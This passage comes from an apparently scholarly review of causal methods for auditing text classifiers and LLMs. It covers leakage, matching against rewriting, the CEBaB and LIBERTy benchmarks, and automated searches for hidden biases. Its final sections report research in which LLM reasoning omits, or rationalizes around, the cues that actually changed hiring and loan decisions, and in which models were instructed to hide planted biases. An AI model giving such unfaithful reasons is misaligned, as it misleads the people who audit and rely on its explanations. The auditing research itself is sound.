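| None | −2.3 |
| Full text | −7.0 |
| Without the paragraphs about the treatment | 3.5 |
| Also without those about the confounder | −2.9 |

Using the full text gave a worse estimate than using no text, and removing too much was about as bad as using none. Removing exactly the right paragraphs gave an estimate whose confidence interval, from 1.2 to 5.8, included the true effect. But the researchers knew which paragraphs to remove because they had generated them. *Detecting and Mitigating Treatment Leakage in Text-Based Causal Inference* (Daoud, Johansson and Jerzak, 2026) adds ways to detect leakage and to test how sensitive a result is to it. For an auditor who wants a total effect, the closest equivalent of leakage is matching on mediators.

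Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, study discounts in online shops, where a product title may contain "clearance" only because someone has already decided to lower the price. They penalize a model during training if its representation reveals the discount, so the model learns what to discard. They acknowledge that the penalty can also remove useful information and doesn't make text written after the decision safe to use.

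Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, instead keep only the words that contain the confounders. In one of their simulations, the treatment depended on a single confounder and overlap was good, but more of the estimated propensities fell below 0.03 or above 0.97 as they gave the propensity model more word features. To find a small set of words that is sufficient, their method predicts the treatment and the outcome from a candidate set and checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are still related. If they are, the set is missing a confounder. They also apply the method to real data, to estimate the effect of intravenous fluids on intensive-care patients. Fluids are not a feature of the clinical notes, so this doesn't test the method on a target attribute that is itself made of words.

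All these methods have to decide how much of the text to keep, which Lin and colleagues describe as a trade-off between fidelity and overlap. A richer representation predicts the outcome better but also tends to produce more extreme propensities. They bound the error that results from leaving something out:

|estimate − true effect| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D.

Here σ² is the average squared error when a model predicts the outcome from the target attribute and the representation, so a smaller σ means better fidelity. ν² is the average squared weight, where a text's weight is 1 divided by the probability of its actual attribute value. C_Y and C_D express how much the omitted attributes would improve the predictions of the outcome and the weights. The analyst can't observe C_Y or C_D and has to assume their values.

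If every text has a propensity of 0.5, ν is 2. If every propensity is 0.1 or 0.9, ν is 3.3, and the same omission can cause two thirds more bias. With σ = 0.5 and ν = 2, an estimated effect of 0.3 keeps its sign as long as C_Y · C_D is below 0.3. Lin's group calls this threshold the "robustness value".

To judge whether such a value is reassuring, researchers can leave out an attribute that probably matters and calculate how large C_Y and C_D become. Lin and colleagues did this with Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, whose relative effect was known from a clinical trial. Leaving out word categories such as "exercise" or "healing" was not nearly enough to reverse the estimate. Hiding the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" came closer to reversing it but still didn't. However, the estimate was imprecise, with ordinary confidence intervals that all included zero.

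### What changes when the outcome comes from a classifier

Most of these papers study how people respond to texts, or use texts to adjust for other influences on people. An auditor can change a text and query the classifier again, which removes some of the problems.

| Problem | With a classifier that the auditor can query again |
|---|---|
| Confounders outside the text, such as who reads which message | Disappears, because the output depends only on the text |
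| Random variation in responses | Disappears, or shrinks when the auditor averages repeated queries |
| No comparable text in the collection | The auditor can write one, if such a text makes sense |
| Attributes that the similarity measure does not register | Stays in matched pairs, but the auditor can edit a suspected attribute and measure its effect |
| One cue that signals several attributes | Stays, but the auditor can test many variants of the cue |
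| A representation that encodes the target attribute | Stays whenever the auditor uses it to search for matches |

An auditor also doesn't need a model to predict the outcomes of existing texts, because the classifier gives them exactly. This perfect fidelity doesn't solve the problem of overlap. Querying an existing text gives only one of Gui and Veitch's two numbers, and the auditor still needs an estimate or a rewrite to get the other.

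When classifier outputs are easy to obtain, it often makes sense to construct texts in which the target attribute is unrelated to everything else. Neubrander and colleagues mention this as an alternative to adjustment, citing *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025), but consider it hard to do and of little use for existing texts. Generating the texts with a language model doesn't ensure that only the target attribute varies. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied features of generated texts and found that a plain comparison was still significantly biased because other features changed too.

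### Checks for leftover confounding

An auditor can start by comparing the two sides of the matched pairs. If the texts with the target attribute are on average 30 words longer than their matches, length is an off-target difference. To find less obvious differences, the auditor can hide the words that define the attribute and train a separate model to predict which side a text comes from. If that model does much better than chance on new pairs, the sides still differ systematically. Some of these differences may be harmless, because they don't affect the classifier's output, or intended, because they are mediators.

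A language model can help name the differences. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) use one to suggest how two groups of texts differ, then have people label other texts to check whether each suggestion holds. The two steps need separate texts because a model that is given enough examples will always find some chance difference between the groups.

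The auditor can then edit the leftover differences separately. In the restaurant example, the review with the rude waiter scores 3.0 stars, and its closest match by edit distance, "Excellent lobster and friendly waiter", scores 4.0. The match lacks the first review's praise of the decor. Adding it raises the match's score to 4.5, so the true effect is 1.5 stars, not the 1.0 measured from the original pair. If a pair differs in several ways, the auditor should try the edits both one at a time and together, because they may interact. Doing this for every pair would mean rewriting the whole collection, but a random sample of 50 pairs may be enough to estimate the average size and direction of the leftover effect.

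Another check is to run the same procedure on a cue that has no effect, as *RATE* did with reviews that start with a vowel. For single words, an auditor can confirm the lack of an effect directly. Suppose replacing "community" with "neighborhood" never changes a toxicity score, but "community" often appears in the same heated discussions as identity terms. If matching gives "community" an effect of 0.05, confounding in the matched pairs is about that large, and an estimate of 0.06 for identity terms is weak evidence of bias. The check is useful only if the cue is correlated with the same confounders as the target attribute. A cue spread evenly over all texts would show almost no effect even if the matches were bad.

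An auditor can swap two names that signal the same race, gender, class and age. The differences in output show how much it varies between names for other reasons. Morla and colleagues also ran the opposite check, planting a large known bias and confirming that their method detected it. Without such a test, a null result could mean that the method isn't sensitive enough.

They also found an error in an earlier draft of their paper. They had divided the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six name groups by the typical difference between two repeated runs, and took the result, about 2.4, as a sign of substantial bias. But even if the model ignores names completely, the range of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the difference between two. They should have compared the gap with the range of six runs that all use the same name.

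## Testing the methods where the true effects are known

When an auditor uses matching to estimate that identity terms have an effect of 0.06 on a toxicity score, there is usually no known true effect to compare the estimate with. Even the people who trained the classifier don't know in advance which cues it uses. According to Toker and colleagues, most evaluations of explanations have therefore relied on indirect signs, such as whether different methods agree with each other or with rules of thumb. But two methods can agree because they make the same mistake, and an explanation that seems sensible may describe how a person would decide rather than how the classifier does.

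A paired benchmark contains texts and counterfactual versions of them in which one attribute has changed. The difference between a classifier's outputs on the two versions is the reference effect, which an explanation method has to estimate without seeing the counterfactual version. The same pairs work for any classifier. The two main benchmarks produce the counterfactual texts in different ways.

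### Reviews that people edited

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB* from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. They asked crowdworkers to edit a review to meet a goal, such as making the service bad or removing any opinion of the food, and to leave everything else unchanged. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five workers labeled the food, service, ambiance and noise in every text as positive, negative or unmentioned, and gave the text one to five stars, so researchers can measure how an edit changes people's ratings as well as the classifier's output.

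The CEBaB paper uses its dataset to test six explanation methods against a simple baseline, which picks a random real review with the attributes that the counterfactual should have. Most of the methods could not beat the baseline, including several that had access to the classifier's internals. Later researchers kept using the dataset for lack of alternatives. *MCCE* (2024), which studies what happens when a method has no access to some of the attributes, describes CEBaB as the only known dataset with approximate counterfactual texts that people had verified.

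CEBaB has three limitations. Its reviews are short. Its causal graph has no arrows between the four attributes, so changing the service never changes the food. Its references are approximations, because workers can only guess what the customer would have written if the evening had gone better.

### Texts from a known process

For LIBERTy, published in January 2026, Toker and colleagues generated both versions of every text themselves. The three datasets consist of interviews between HR staff and nurses, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. The classifier predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work, which of three diseases the patient has, or how strong the applicant is. The texts average more than 300 words, and there are between 932 and 1,317 test pairs per dataset. An applicant's statement comes about as follows:

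1. A program draws gender, race and age at random. It computes education, work experience and the other attributes from equations, each of which includes a random term.
2. It draws a persona, with details such as the applicant's motivation, and a template based on the structure of a real personal statement.
3. GPT-4o writes the statement from the attributes, persona and template. Its own randomness is switched off, so the same input should always give the same text.
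4. For the counterfactual version, the program changes one attribute and recomputes those that depend on it, using the same random terms. GPT-4o then writes a new statement with the same persona and template.

The equation for work experience, for example, is

W = round(0.5 · A + 0.3 · E + ε),

limited to values from 0 to 2. A is the age group (0 to 2), E is education (0 for high school, 3 for a doctorate) and ε is the random term. Take two applicants in the middle age group (A = 1) with a bachelor's degree (E = 1), one with ε = 0.3 and the other with ε = −0.1. The sums are 1.1 and 0.7, so both get W = 1, which stands for 6 to 10 years of experience. With a doctorate, the sums would be 1.7 and 1.3. The first applicant would move up to 11 years or more, and the second would stay at 6 to 10.

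The random terms do not appear in the statements, so neither a rewriter nor a search for similar texts can distinguish these two applicants. Some error in the estimated individual effects is therefore unavoidable when a change spreads to mediators. Average effects do not have this problem, because a method only needs the correct share of applicants who move up.

### Two ways to score an explanation

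A classifier with several labels outputs a probability for each, so an effect is a list of changes. Let e be the reference effect and ê the estimate. Abraham and colleagues proposed three measures of the distance between them:

- the Euclidean distance, ‖e − ê‖;
- the cosine distance, 1 − cos(e, ê), which compares only the directions;
- the difference in length, |‖e‖ − ‖ê‖|, which compares only the sizes.

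The error distance in the results below is the mean of the three, averaged over texts and changes. Suppose more education changes the probabilities of "weak", "qualified" and "outstanding" by −0.3, 0 and 0.3.

| Estimate | Euclidean | Cosine | Length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, 0, 0.1 (too small) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.3, 0, −0.3 (wrong direction) | 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 0.95 |

Many methods produce importance scores on a scale of their own, which makes an error distance meaningless. Order-faithfulness asks only whether a method ranks effects correctly. For two changes to the same text, with reference effects e₁ and e₂, it is the share of labels for which

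sign(e₁ − e₂) = sign(ê₁ − ê₂),

averaged over texts and pairs of changes. If education really raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.3 and volunteering raises it by 0.1, estimates of 0.9 and 0.2 are far too large but count as correct for that label.

Random guessing would score 0.5 if no two effects were exactly equal, but ties can push the score lower. If a classifier gives two rewrites the same output, their estimated effects are equal, which is correct only if the true effects are equal too. This may explain why rewriting scored only 0.10 in LIBERTy on the forum posts with Llama 3.1 as the classifier.

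### The ranking reverses

Gat and colleagues tested rewriting and matching on CEBaB in 2023, with five classifiers and 24 kinds of change. The table compares their average errors with those from LIBERTy, which also used five classifiers. The LIBERTy figures for matching average over three matches. The classifiers and labels differ between the benchmarks, so only the ranking within each column is informative.

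| Method | CEBaB error, one text | CEBaB error, ten texts | LIBERTy error | LIBERTy order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Rewriting, prompted model | 0.30–0.32 | 0.28–0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching, embedding trained on a causal graph | 0.52 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Matching, same attributes | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, similar attribute probabilities | – | – | 0.44 | 0.69 |
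| Matching, general sentence embedding | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Matching at random | 0.66 | 0.54 | – | – |

Every form of rewriting beat every form of matching by a wide margin on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy every form of matching in the table beat rewriting. The encoder trained to predict the label did no better than random on CEBaB when it used a single match, but it came first on LIBERTy.

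Averaging over ten texts helped random matching about as much as it helped any other method. Ten random matches (0.54) were almost as good as the single best match found by the specially trained embedding (0.52). Much of the benefit therefore comes from averaging out the peculiarities of individual reviews, however similarity is measured.

Toker and colleagues also tested LEACE, which erases an attribute from the classifier's internal representation. They used it only on the forum posts, where erasing a symptom has a clear meaning, and only with the three classifiers they had trained. On those posts and classifiers, the average error was 0.65 for LEACE, 0.59 for rewriting, and 0.43 for matching with a general sentence embedding.

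### Possible explanations

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB gives higher scores to methods that imitate its human editors. If so, a rewriter trained on their edits should do best. T5 had this training and did best, beating ChatGPT, a much larger model.

Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark in which GPT-4, rather than a person, made the reference edits. It edited tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change to alter the apparent age, gender or job of the writer. On this benchmark, ChatGPT's rewrites had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. As they acknowledge, a language model also wrote the references, which may have favoured ChatGPT. Matching was also at a disadvantage because it could choose only among tweets on other subjects.

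Changes in LIBERTy also spread to mediators, which a rewriter may leave alone, but this doesn't seem to be the main explanation. If it were, rewriting should do best on the forum posts, where changes spread least because only two of the seven symptoms influence another one (light sensitivity and nasal congestion can both worsen a headache). Rewriting did worst there, with an error of 0.67, compared with 0.47 for the interviews and 0.52 for the personal statements. In a test on personal statements, telling the rewriter which attributes were mediators didn't clearly help either. The error was 0.57, compared with 0.55 for a prompt that only listed the confounders.

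The way GPT-4o produces the references may matter more. In one example, the program removes a patient's slight weakness. Deleting a sentence or two could make this change, but GPT-4o rewrites the whole post and adds that the patient, a psychiatric technician, finds "deep fulfillment" in the work. In another example, a nurse's gender and department change. The original nurse trained for a higher license before choosing a lower one, while the new nurse wanted to enter the field quickly. The reference effects include the effect of all these differences on the classifier's output, so a more precise rewrite that changed only the intended attribute would score worse.

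This can't be the whole explanation, because a matched text doesn't reproduce GPT-4o's incidental changes either. Confounding may also have raised the scores for matching. In the forum posts, the disease causes all the symptoms, so a post that mentions strong light sensitivity tends to have other signs of migraine too. Even a poor match therefore moves the output toward "migraine", the same direction as the true effect. A baseline of random matches would show how much this contributes, but LIBERTy doesn't include one. The order-faithfulness scores of around 0.7 on these posts may therefore overstate how good the matches are.

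The task-trained encoder probably did well partly because it resembled one of the classifiers. Both were DeBERTa models trained to predict the same labels. The encoder's error was 0.16 for that classifier, 0.39 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.48 for GPT-4o, and its lead over matching on attribute probabilities was 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04 respectively. Auditors of large general models can therefore expect little benefit from this encoder. The other matching methods also beat rewriting on average, so the wider reversal doesn't depend on it.

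Even the low error for DeBERTa is puzzling, because matches chosen by a similar model should tend to get the same output as the original, as with the bland lobster. The CEBaB results show signs of this problem, since the task-trained encoder did better than random matching on Euclidean distance but worse on direction. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task makes the matches more meaningful, but that doesn't explain why similar training failed on CEBaB. Their result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

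The most relevant case for hiring audits may be GPT-4o judging personal statements. In that case, rewriting had the lowest error of all the methods (0.43, versus 0.50 for the task-trained encoder), although the encoder ranked individual effects slightly better (0.65 versus 0.60). The rewriter was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

### The objection that the texts are synthetic

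LIBERTy's texts come from a language model, and its causal graphs are simplifications. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation only has to describe the classifier, not the real world. In their results, for example, changing an applicant's work experience shifts the simulated hiring label by 0.866, summed over the three labels, but shifts DeBERTa's output by only 0.285. A correct explanation of DeBERTa should report the smaller effect, even though DeBERTa has failed to learn the larger one.

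They add that language models write a growing share of real texts, and that people found the synthetic ones convincing. Thirteen annotators rated the fluency of the texts at 4.85 out of 5 and the plausibility of the counterfactual versions at 4.44. The annotators found 94.2% of the intended attribute values in the texts, though only 84.7% in the personal statements.

The reply deals well with the complaint about unrealistic causal graphs, but it is less convincing about the language, because GPT-4o was told to mention every attribute explicitly. One applicant introduces herself as a "41-year-old Black/African American woman" and later credits her "medium socioeconomic background" for her work ethic. Few real applicants write like this. Such statements make attributes easy to identify automatically, and the models that did this for the matching methods were right 90% to 96% of the time. Matching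 on attributes would probably be less accurate for real CVs, which often only hint at them.

### A theorem about order-faithfulness

Gat and colleagues proved in 2023 that every method based on approximate counterfactual texts is order-faithful. Their theorem is about average effects: if one change gets a higher expected score than another, its true average effect is also higher, and vice versa. The argument has three premises:

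1. The texts are a random sample from the population of interest.
2. The output for an approximate counterfactual text equals the output for the true one plus an error, ε.
3. The average of ε is zero.

The errors then cancel, so the estimated average effects and their order are right in expectation. The first premise concerns sampling, and the second only defines ε. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third premise, which assumes that the method is unbiased.

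An example from Gat's group shows how rewriting texts with a language model can fail. A patient has a cough and a sore throat, and the cough can make the throat worse. The group asked GPT-4 to weaken the cough and reminded it of this link. One rewrite barely changed the sore throat, while another made it clearly milder. Suppose the throat would improve in 70% of such cases but improves in only 50% of the rewrites. If that improvement lowers a classifier's output by 0.5, the estimated effect is off by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average. Generating more rewrites would not correct this error. Gat's group note that a language model may get such probabilities wrong, and suggest weighting the rewrites differently to compensate.

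A biased method can still rank effects correctly, for example if every estimate is too high by 0.1. But if two changes have true effects of 0.5 and 0.3, and the method underestimates only the first by 0.3, it estimates 0.2 and 0.3 and ranks them in the wrong order.

Rewriting's order-faithfulness of 0.49 on LIBERTy concerns individual effects, so it does not contradict the theorem. Errors that average to zero can still put the attributes in the wrong order for a single text. Toker and colleagues also measured whether each method ranks the attributes correctly by their average effects, which is a fairer test. Rewriting put 77% of the pairs of attributes in the right order for the interviews, 48% for the forum posts and 60% for the personal statements. The task-trained encoder got 86%, 88% and 78%. With unbiased estimates and enough texts, all these figures should be close to 100%.

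The third premise is therefore doubtful, especially for rewriting on the forum posts. The evidence is not conclusive, because this test ranks attributes by the absolute size of their effects, which random errors tend to inflate, and some effects are nearly tied. For example, Llama 3.1's sensitivity to the seven attributes in the interviews ranged only from 0.208 to 0.227. Seven attributes also form only 21 pairs, and a random ranking orders 10.5 of them correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3. For GPT-4o's predictions about the nurses, rewriting ordered 20 of the 21 pairs correctly.

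The theorem's other half says that methods which use only existing texts, their outputs and the target attribute can always be misled. Suppose good food raises a classifier's output by 0.5 and good service raises it by 0.3. Suppose also that some attribute nobody has recorded, such as a particular writing style, occurs in all reviews with bad food and in no others. Now imagine a second classifier that adds 0.4 for bad food and subtracts 0.4 for that style. The two adjustments cancel in every existing review, so both classifiers give the same outputs. But improving the food while keeping the style raises the second classifier's output by only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is less than the effect of service. (The printed proof has the signs the other way round, which would widen the gap between the effects instead of reversing their order.)

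Both halves of the theorem apply to matching, because it approximates counterfactual texts but uses only existing texts and their outputs. In this example it would report an effect of 0.5 for food with either classifier, because every review with good food also lacks the style. The errors no longer average to zero, so the guarantee does not apply. A rewrite that changed the food and kept the style would give the correct 0.1. Testing on LIBERTy can't reveal this weakness, because its program draws personas and templates independently of the attributes, whereas writing style may be a hidden confounder in real collections.

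## Finding cues that nobody has named in advance

The methods so far measure the effect of a cue that someone has already chosen, so an auditor who tests gender, race and length learns nothing about any other cue. Some cues are hard to guess. For example, one leading reward model often gives an answer a higher score with three spaces between words instead of one. Wang and colleagues found this with an automated search, which generates candidate cues and varies each one in many texts to see whether the output changes.

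### Where candidates come from

If the classifier is linear, the words with the largest weights are natural candidates. Wang and Culotta started from such a list, in which "seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, had a larger weight than "failure".

General language models have no single weight for each word, but an auditor can look for features that predict their outputs. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes one way to do this. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, converts each text's embedding into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. A regression selects the features that best predict the output. A language model then compares texts in which a feature is strongly active with texts in which it is absent, and describes the difference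 in words. A feature that predicts the output may only be correlated with the real cause.

Another approach is to compare two groups of texts, such as those with high and low scores. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) gave GPT-3 samples from two collections and asked what was more often true of one than of the other. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) addresses two problems with this approach. Random samples can look too similar for GPT-3 to notice a difference, so the method picks samples that represent the difference well. GPT-3 also tended to describe a collection as a whole, so a second prompt turns each description into a statement that one can check for a single text.

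He and colleagues have a language model explain why a reward model preferred one of two answers to the same prompt, then put each proposed cue through the two-way test described earlier. Of GPT-4o's proposals, 35.6% passed, compared with 21.1% of the attributes it picked from a fixed list. The researchers also trained a small model on the results of earlier tests, but still only 48.4% of its proposals passed.

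Wang and colleagues search for cues in rounds. A language model reads answers with their scores and suggests cues, and after each round of tests it writes variations on the most promising ones. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, so the model first suggested spelling errors, which lowered the score by 0.40 on average. Later variations were repeated words (−0.76), extra spaces (+0.91) and triple spaces (+0.41). The researchers tested 17 final candidates on new prompts, and 13 still raised the score significantly. *BiasScope* (2026) also works in rounds, but it starts from a few known biases of language models that judge answers, such as a preference for longer answers, and looks for related ones.

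In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) search for a complete scoring guide instead. They train a language model to write guides that lead a judge to prefer the same answers as the reward model. For one reward model, a judge using the resulting guides matched about 76% of its preferences on new pairs. One guide gave high scores to concrete deliverables "even if minor inaccuracies", which suggests that the reward model may overlook small errors. But if long answers usually contain lists, a guide that favors lists will agree with a reward model that only favors length, so each line of a guide still needs to be tested.

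### A search from start to finish

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole search for language models that make yes-or-no decisions. Seven models from 2025 decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admit students (1,500 synthetic applications). The researchers wanted cues that change the decision without appearing as a reason in the model's written reasoning. The search works as follows:

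1. Convert the inputs for a task into embeddings, sort them into 10 clusters and take three representative inputs from each, 30 in total.
2. Ask OpenAI's o3 which attributes of these 30 inputs might influence a decision. For each attribute, o3 also writes an instruction for adding it and one for removing it.
3. Have GPT-4.1-mini follow the instructions to write two versions of each input, one with the attribute and one without.
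4. Have GPT-5.2 rate up to 100 pairs per attribute for off-target differences, and drop the attribute if fewer than 75% of the pairs are acceptable.
5. Run the model on the original inputs, and drop any attribute that it gives as a reason in more than 30% of its responses.
6. Run the model on both versions of 200 inputs, then on twice as many in each further round. Report the attribute if it changes the decisions significantly and the model cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

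The final tests used between 766 and 2,500 inputs per attribute. The whole study cost about $5,000 in model calls.

In step 2, o3 sees the inputs but none of the decisions. It therefore can't fit its proposals to chance patterns in the decisions, but it also can't notice anything that only the decisions would reveal. For example, it would be unlikely to propose triple spaces. The prompt also asks what might influence a "malicious or biased human" and mentions protected attributes as an example, so the researchers had pointed o3 toward gender and race even though they didn't list them.

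### What the filter catches and what it lets through

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 556 candidates across the three tasks. The filter in step 4 dropped 235 of them (42%), including 167 of the 257 for hiring. Many of these were rightly dropped. GPT-4.1-mini changed the length of résumés by adding or cutting responsibilities and achievements, so only 10% of the pairs were acceptable. To vary the prestige of an applicant's school, it sometimes replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college.

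One of the researchers checked GPT-5.2's ratings by rating 75 pairs on the same 1-to-5 scale. Their ratings were within one point of each other 80% of the time and differed by 0.91 points on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample contained equally many pairs at each of GPT-5.2's five ratings, so someone who rated every pair 3 would have been within one point 60% of the time, with an average difference of 1.2. A one-point difference can also change whether a pair counts as acceptable, which requires at least a 4. Most disagreements were over pairs that the researcher accepted and GPT-5.2 criticized, so the filter may be too strict more often than too lax.

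It still lets some off-target differences through. Up to a quarter of an attribute's rated pairs can be unacceptable, and those pairs stay in the test. In a published pair for formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation", while the formal one wants a "much-needed" vacation with family. The formal version also gives a better reason for the loan, and the model approved only that version. The instructions also tell GPT-5.2 to accept any change that the attribute directly entails. Some résumés in the Spanish version gained a line about translating technical documents, which is work experience as well as a language skill.

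The filter also affects which cues can appear in the results. A small edit can change a name, a pronoun or a single statement, so these attributes tend to pass. The attempts to vary age and résumé length failed, so we can't tell from the study whether either influences the decisions.

### McNemar's test with one candidate and with fifty

Suppose an auditor tests a cue by running 1,500 loan applications through the model, each with and without the cue. In 60 pairs, the model approves only the version with the cue, in 30 it approves only the version without it, and in the other 1,410 both versions get the same decision. The cue raises the approval rate by (60 − 30)/1,500, or 2 percentage points.

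McNemar's test asks whether a split as uneven as 60 to 30 could easily arise by chance. It ignores the pairs without a flip. If b pairs flip one way and c the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10.

If the cue had no effect, the probability of a value of 10 or more would be about 0.0016. That is far below the usual threshold of 0.05, so an auditor who had tested only this cue could call the effect significant.

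If none of the 50 candidate cues had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of candidates, to 0.05/50 = 0.001, which keeps the probability of any false alarm at 5% or less. The cue with p = 0.0016 fails this stricter threshold. A split of 61 to 29 would have passed, with p = 0.0007, so a narrow failure is not evidence that a cue has no effect.

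Checking the results after every round creates more opportunities for false alarms, so Arcuschin and colleagues use much stricter thresholds early on. If the final threshold is 0.001, a cue tested on a quarter of the inputs passes only if its p-value is below about 5 in 100 billion. They correct for the number of candidates within each combination of model and task, but not across the 21 combinations. So even if no cue had any effect, about one combination would produce a false alarm, which is few compared with the 52 effects they report.

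Only 35 of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, even though all 52 passed a stricter test. This is probably because the formula for the intervals treats the decisions with and without the cue as two unrelated samples. In the loan example, if the model approves about half of all applications, such a formula gives an interval from −1.6 to 5.6 points, while one that accounts for the pairing gives 0.8 to 3.2. The published intervals are therefore probably too wide, and they are a poor reason to dismiss the other 17 effects.

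### Results for hiring, loans and admissions

The average effect was 3.4 percentage points, and the range was 1.5 to 6.0. In the table, each attribute made acceptance more likely.

| Task | Attribute | Models affected, out of seven | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female rather than male | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black rather than white | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish fluency | 1 | 4.0 |
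| Loans | Female rather than male | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Minority race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Female rather than male | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority race or ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender effect favored women, and every race or ethnicity effect favored the minority group. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for bias, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

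Earlier manual audits had not identified Spanish fluency, good English or formal tone as cues. To investigate the Spanish effect, the researchers added fluency in one of four languages to 200 résumés and tested four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2.0 points, and Mandarin had a large effect on only one model. The researchers think this suggests that the models respond partly to ethnicity, but the reason may instead be that Spanish is more useful to an American employer than French or German. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because an effect of 4.5 points on 200 résumés is a net change of nine decisions, and none of the effects was statistically significant after correction. The researchers also didn't test QwQ-32B, the model in which the search had found the Spanish effect.

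The table doesn't rank the strongest influences on these decisions, because the search excludes cues that the models cite. In hiring, living near the job raised acceptance by 20.0 points, and willingness to learn raised it by 18.0. Good English had an effect of 21.5 points in hiring, but the model cited it in 79% of its responses there, whereas the models rarely cited it in loan decisions.

The search also misses many small effects. At typical sample sizes, an effect must be about 4 to 5 points for the search to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the average effect it found was smaller than that. A follow-up tested nine hiring cues on Gemma 3 12B, using three new sets of rewrites. The four cues that the search had flagged in other models had an average effect of 1.6 points, and the five it had not flagged, including a professional email address, averaged 2.0.

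The strict tests used by Arcuschin and colleagues make their list of cues incomplete. They probably also make the reported effects too large, since a true effect of 3 points is most likely to pass when chance has pushed the estimate upward. The paper instead describes its effect sizes as lower bounds because the tests are so strict.

They also planted biases by instructing a model to always approve or reject applicants with a certain attribute and to hide this in its reasoning. The search detected 34 of 40. This confirms that the tests can find strong hidden biases, but it doesn't show how well they find 3-point effects. It also doesn't test whether o3 would propose the right cue, because the researchers chose the attributes from the search's own candidates.

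### Pronouns, names and labels

Six of the candidate cues in the hiring task were versions of gender. Some pairs changed the pronouns from "He/him" to "She/her", others changed the first name from "Neil" to "Neila", and others added a label, as in "male Director". For Claude Sonnet 4, four versions passed and two failed because the model cited gender too often. For GPT-4.1, three passed, one failed for the same reason, and two had no significant effect or were not part of the run. For Gemma 3 27B, only one passed, but its effect of 5.0 points was among the largest.

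Different verdicts on two gender cues don't establish that their effects differ, because one may fall just short of the threshold while the other just passes. Even a single cue can give varying results. On Gemma 3 12B, one had effects of 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points with three sets of rewrites of the same résumés. The models may still react to some signals of gender and not to others, since a name also suggests age and class, and hardly any real résumé contains the words "male Director". An auditor who wants to know whether names matter more than pronouns should make both edits to the same texts and test the difference between the two effects.

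The effects share a direction, which is good evidence that the models respond to gender in some form. But the size of each effect is specific to the edit that produced it. Another auditor can check the claim "changing the pronouns raised acceptance by 3 points", whereas "gender has an effect of 3 points" does not specify the edit.

### Why a model's stated reasons are no substitute

A model's reasoning often omits cues that changed its decision. Reading the reasoning would take much less work than testing hundreds of cues, but it isn't a reliable substitute. In one pair of applications, a janitor with an income of $156,564 applied for a loan. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, and its reasoning cited the income as implausible for a janitor and a sign of possible fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved the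 loan and cited his strong income. The income was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the different decisions.

A flipped decision in a single pair could be a coincidence, since these models sample their answers at random. The published effect and p-value for ethnicity imply that roughly 150 decisions flipped, about 120 in favor of the minority applicant and 30 against. If random flips are equally common in both directions, ethnicity accounts for about 90 of the 150, or 60%. The model's reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flipped decisions, so it must have left ethnicity out in nearly all of the decisions that ethnicity changed.

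The evidence for religion is weaker. The effect of 3.7 points comes from roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favor of applicants from minority religions and 130 against. By the same reasoning, religion accounts for only the difference, about 90 flips, or 26%. A model that cited religion in exactly those flips would still be below the 30% limit, and the search would classify the cue as hidden. The actual citation rate was 12.4%, which is low but doesn't mean that the reasoning omitted religion in seven out of eight decisions where it mattered.

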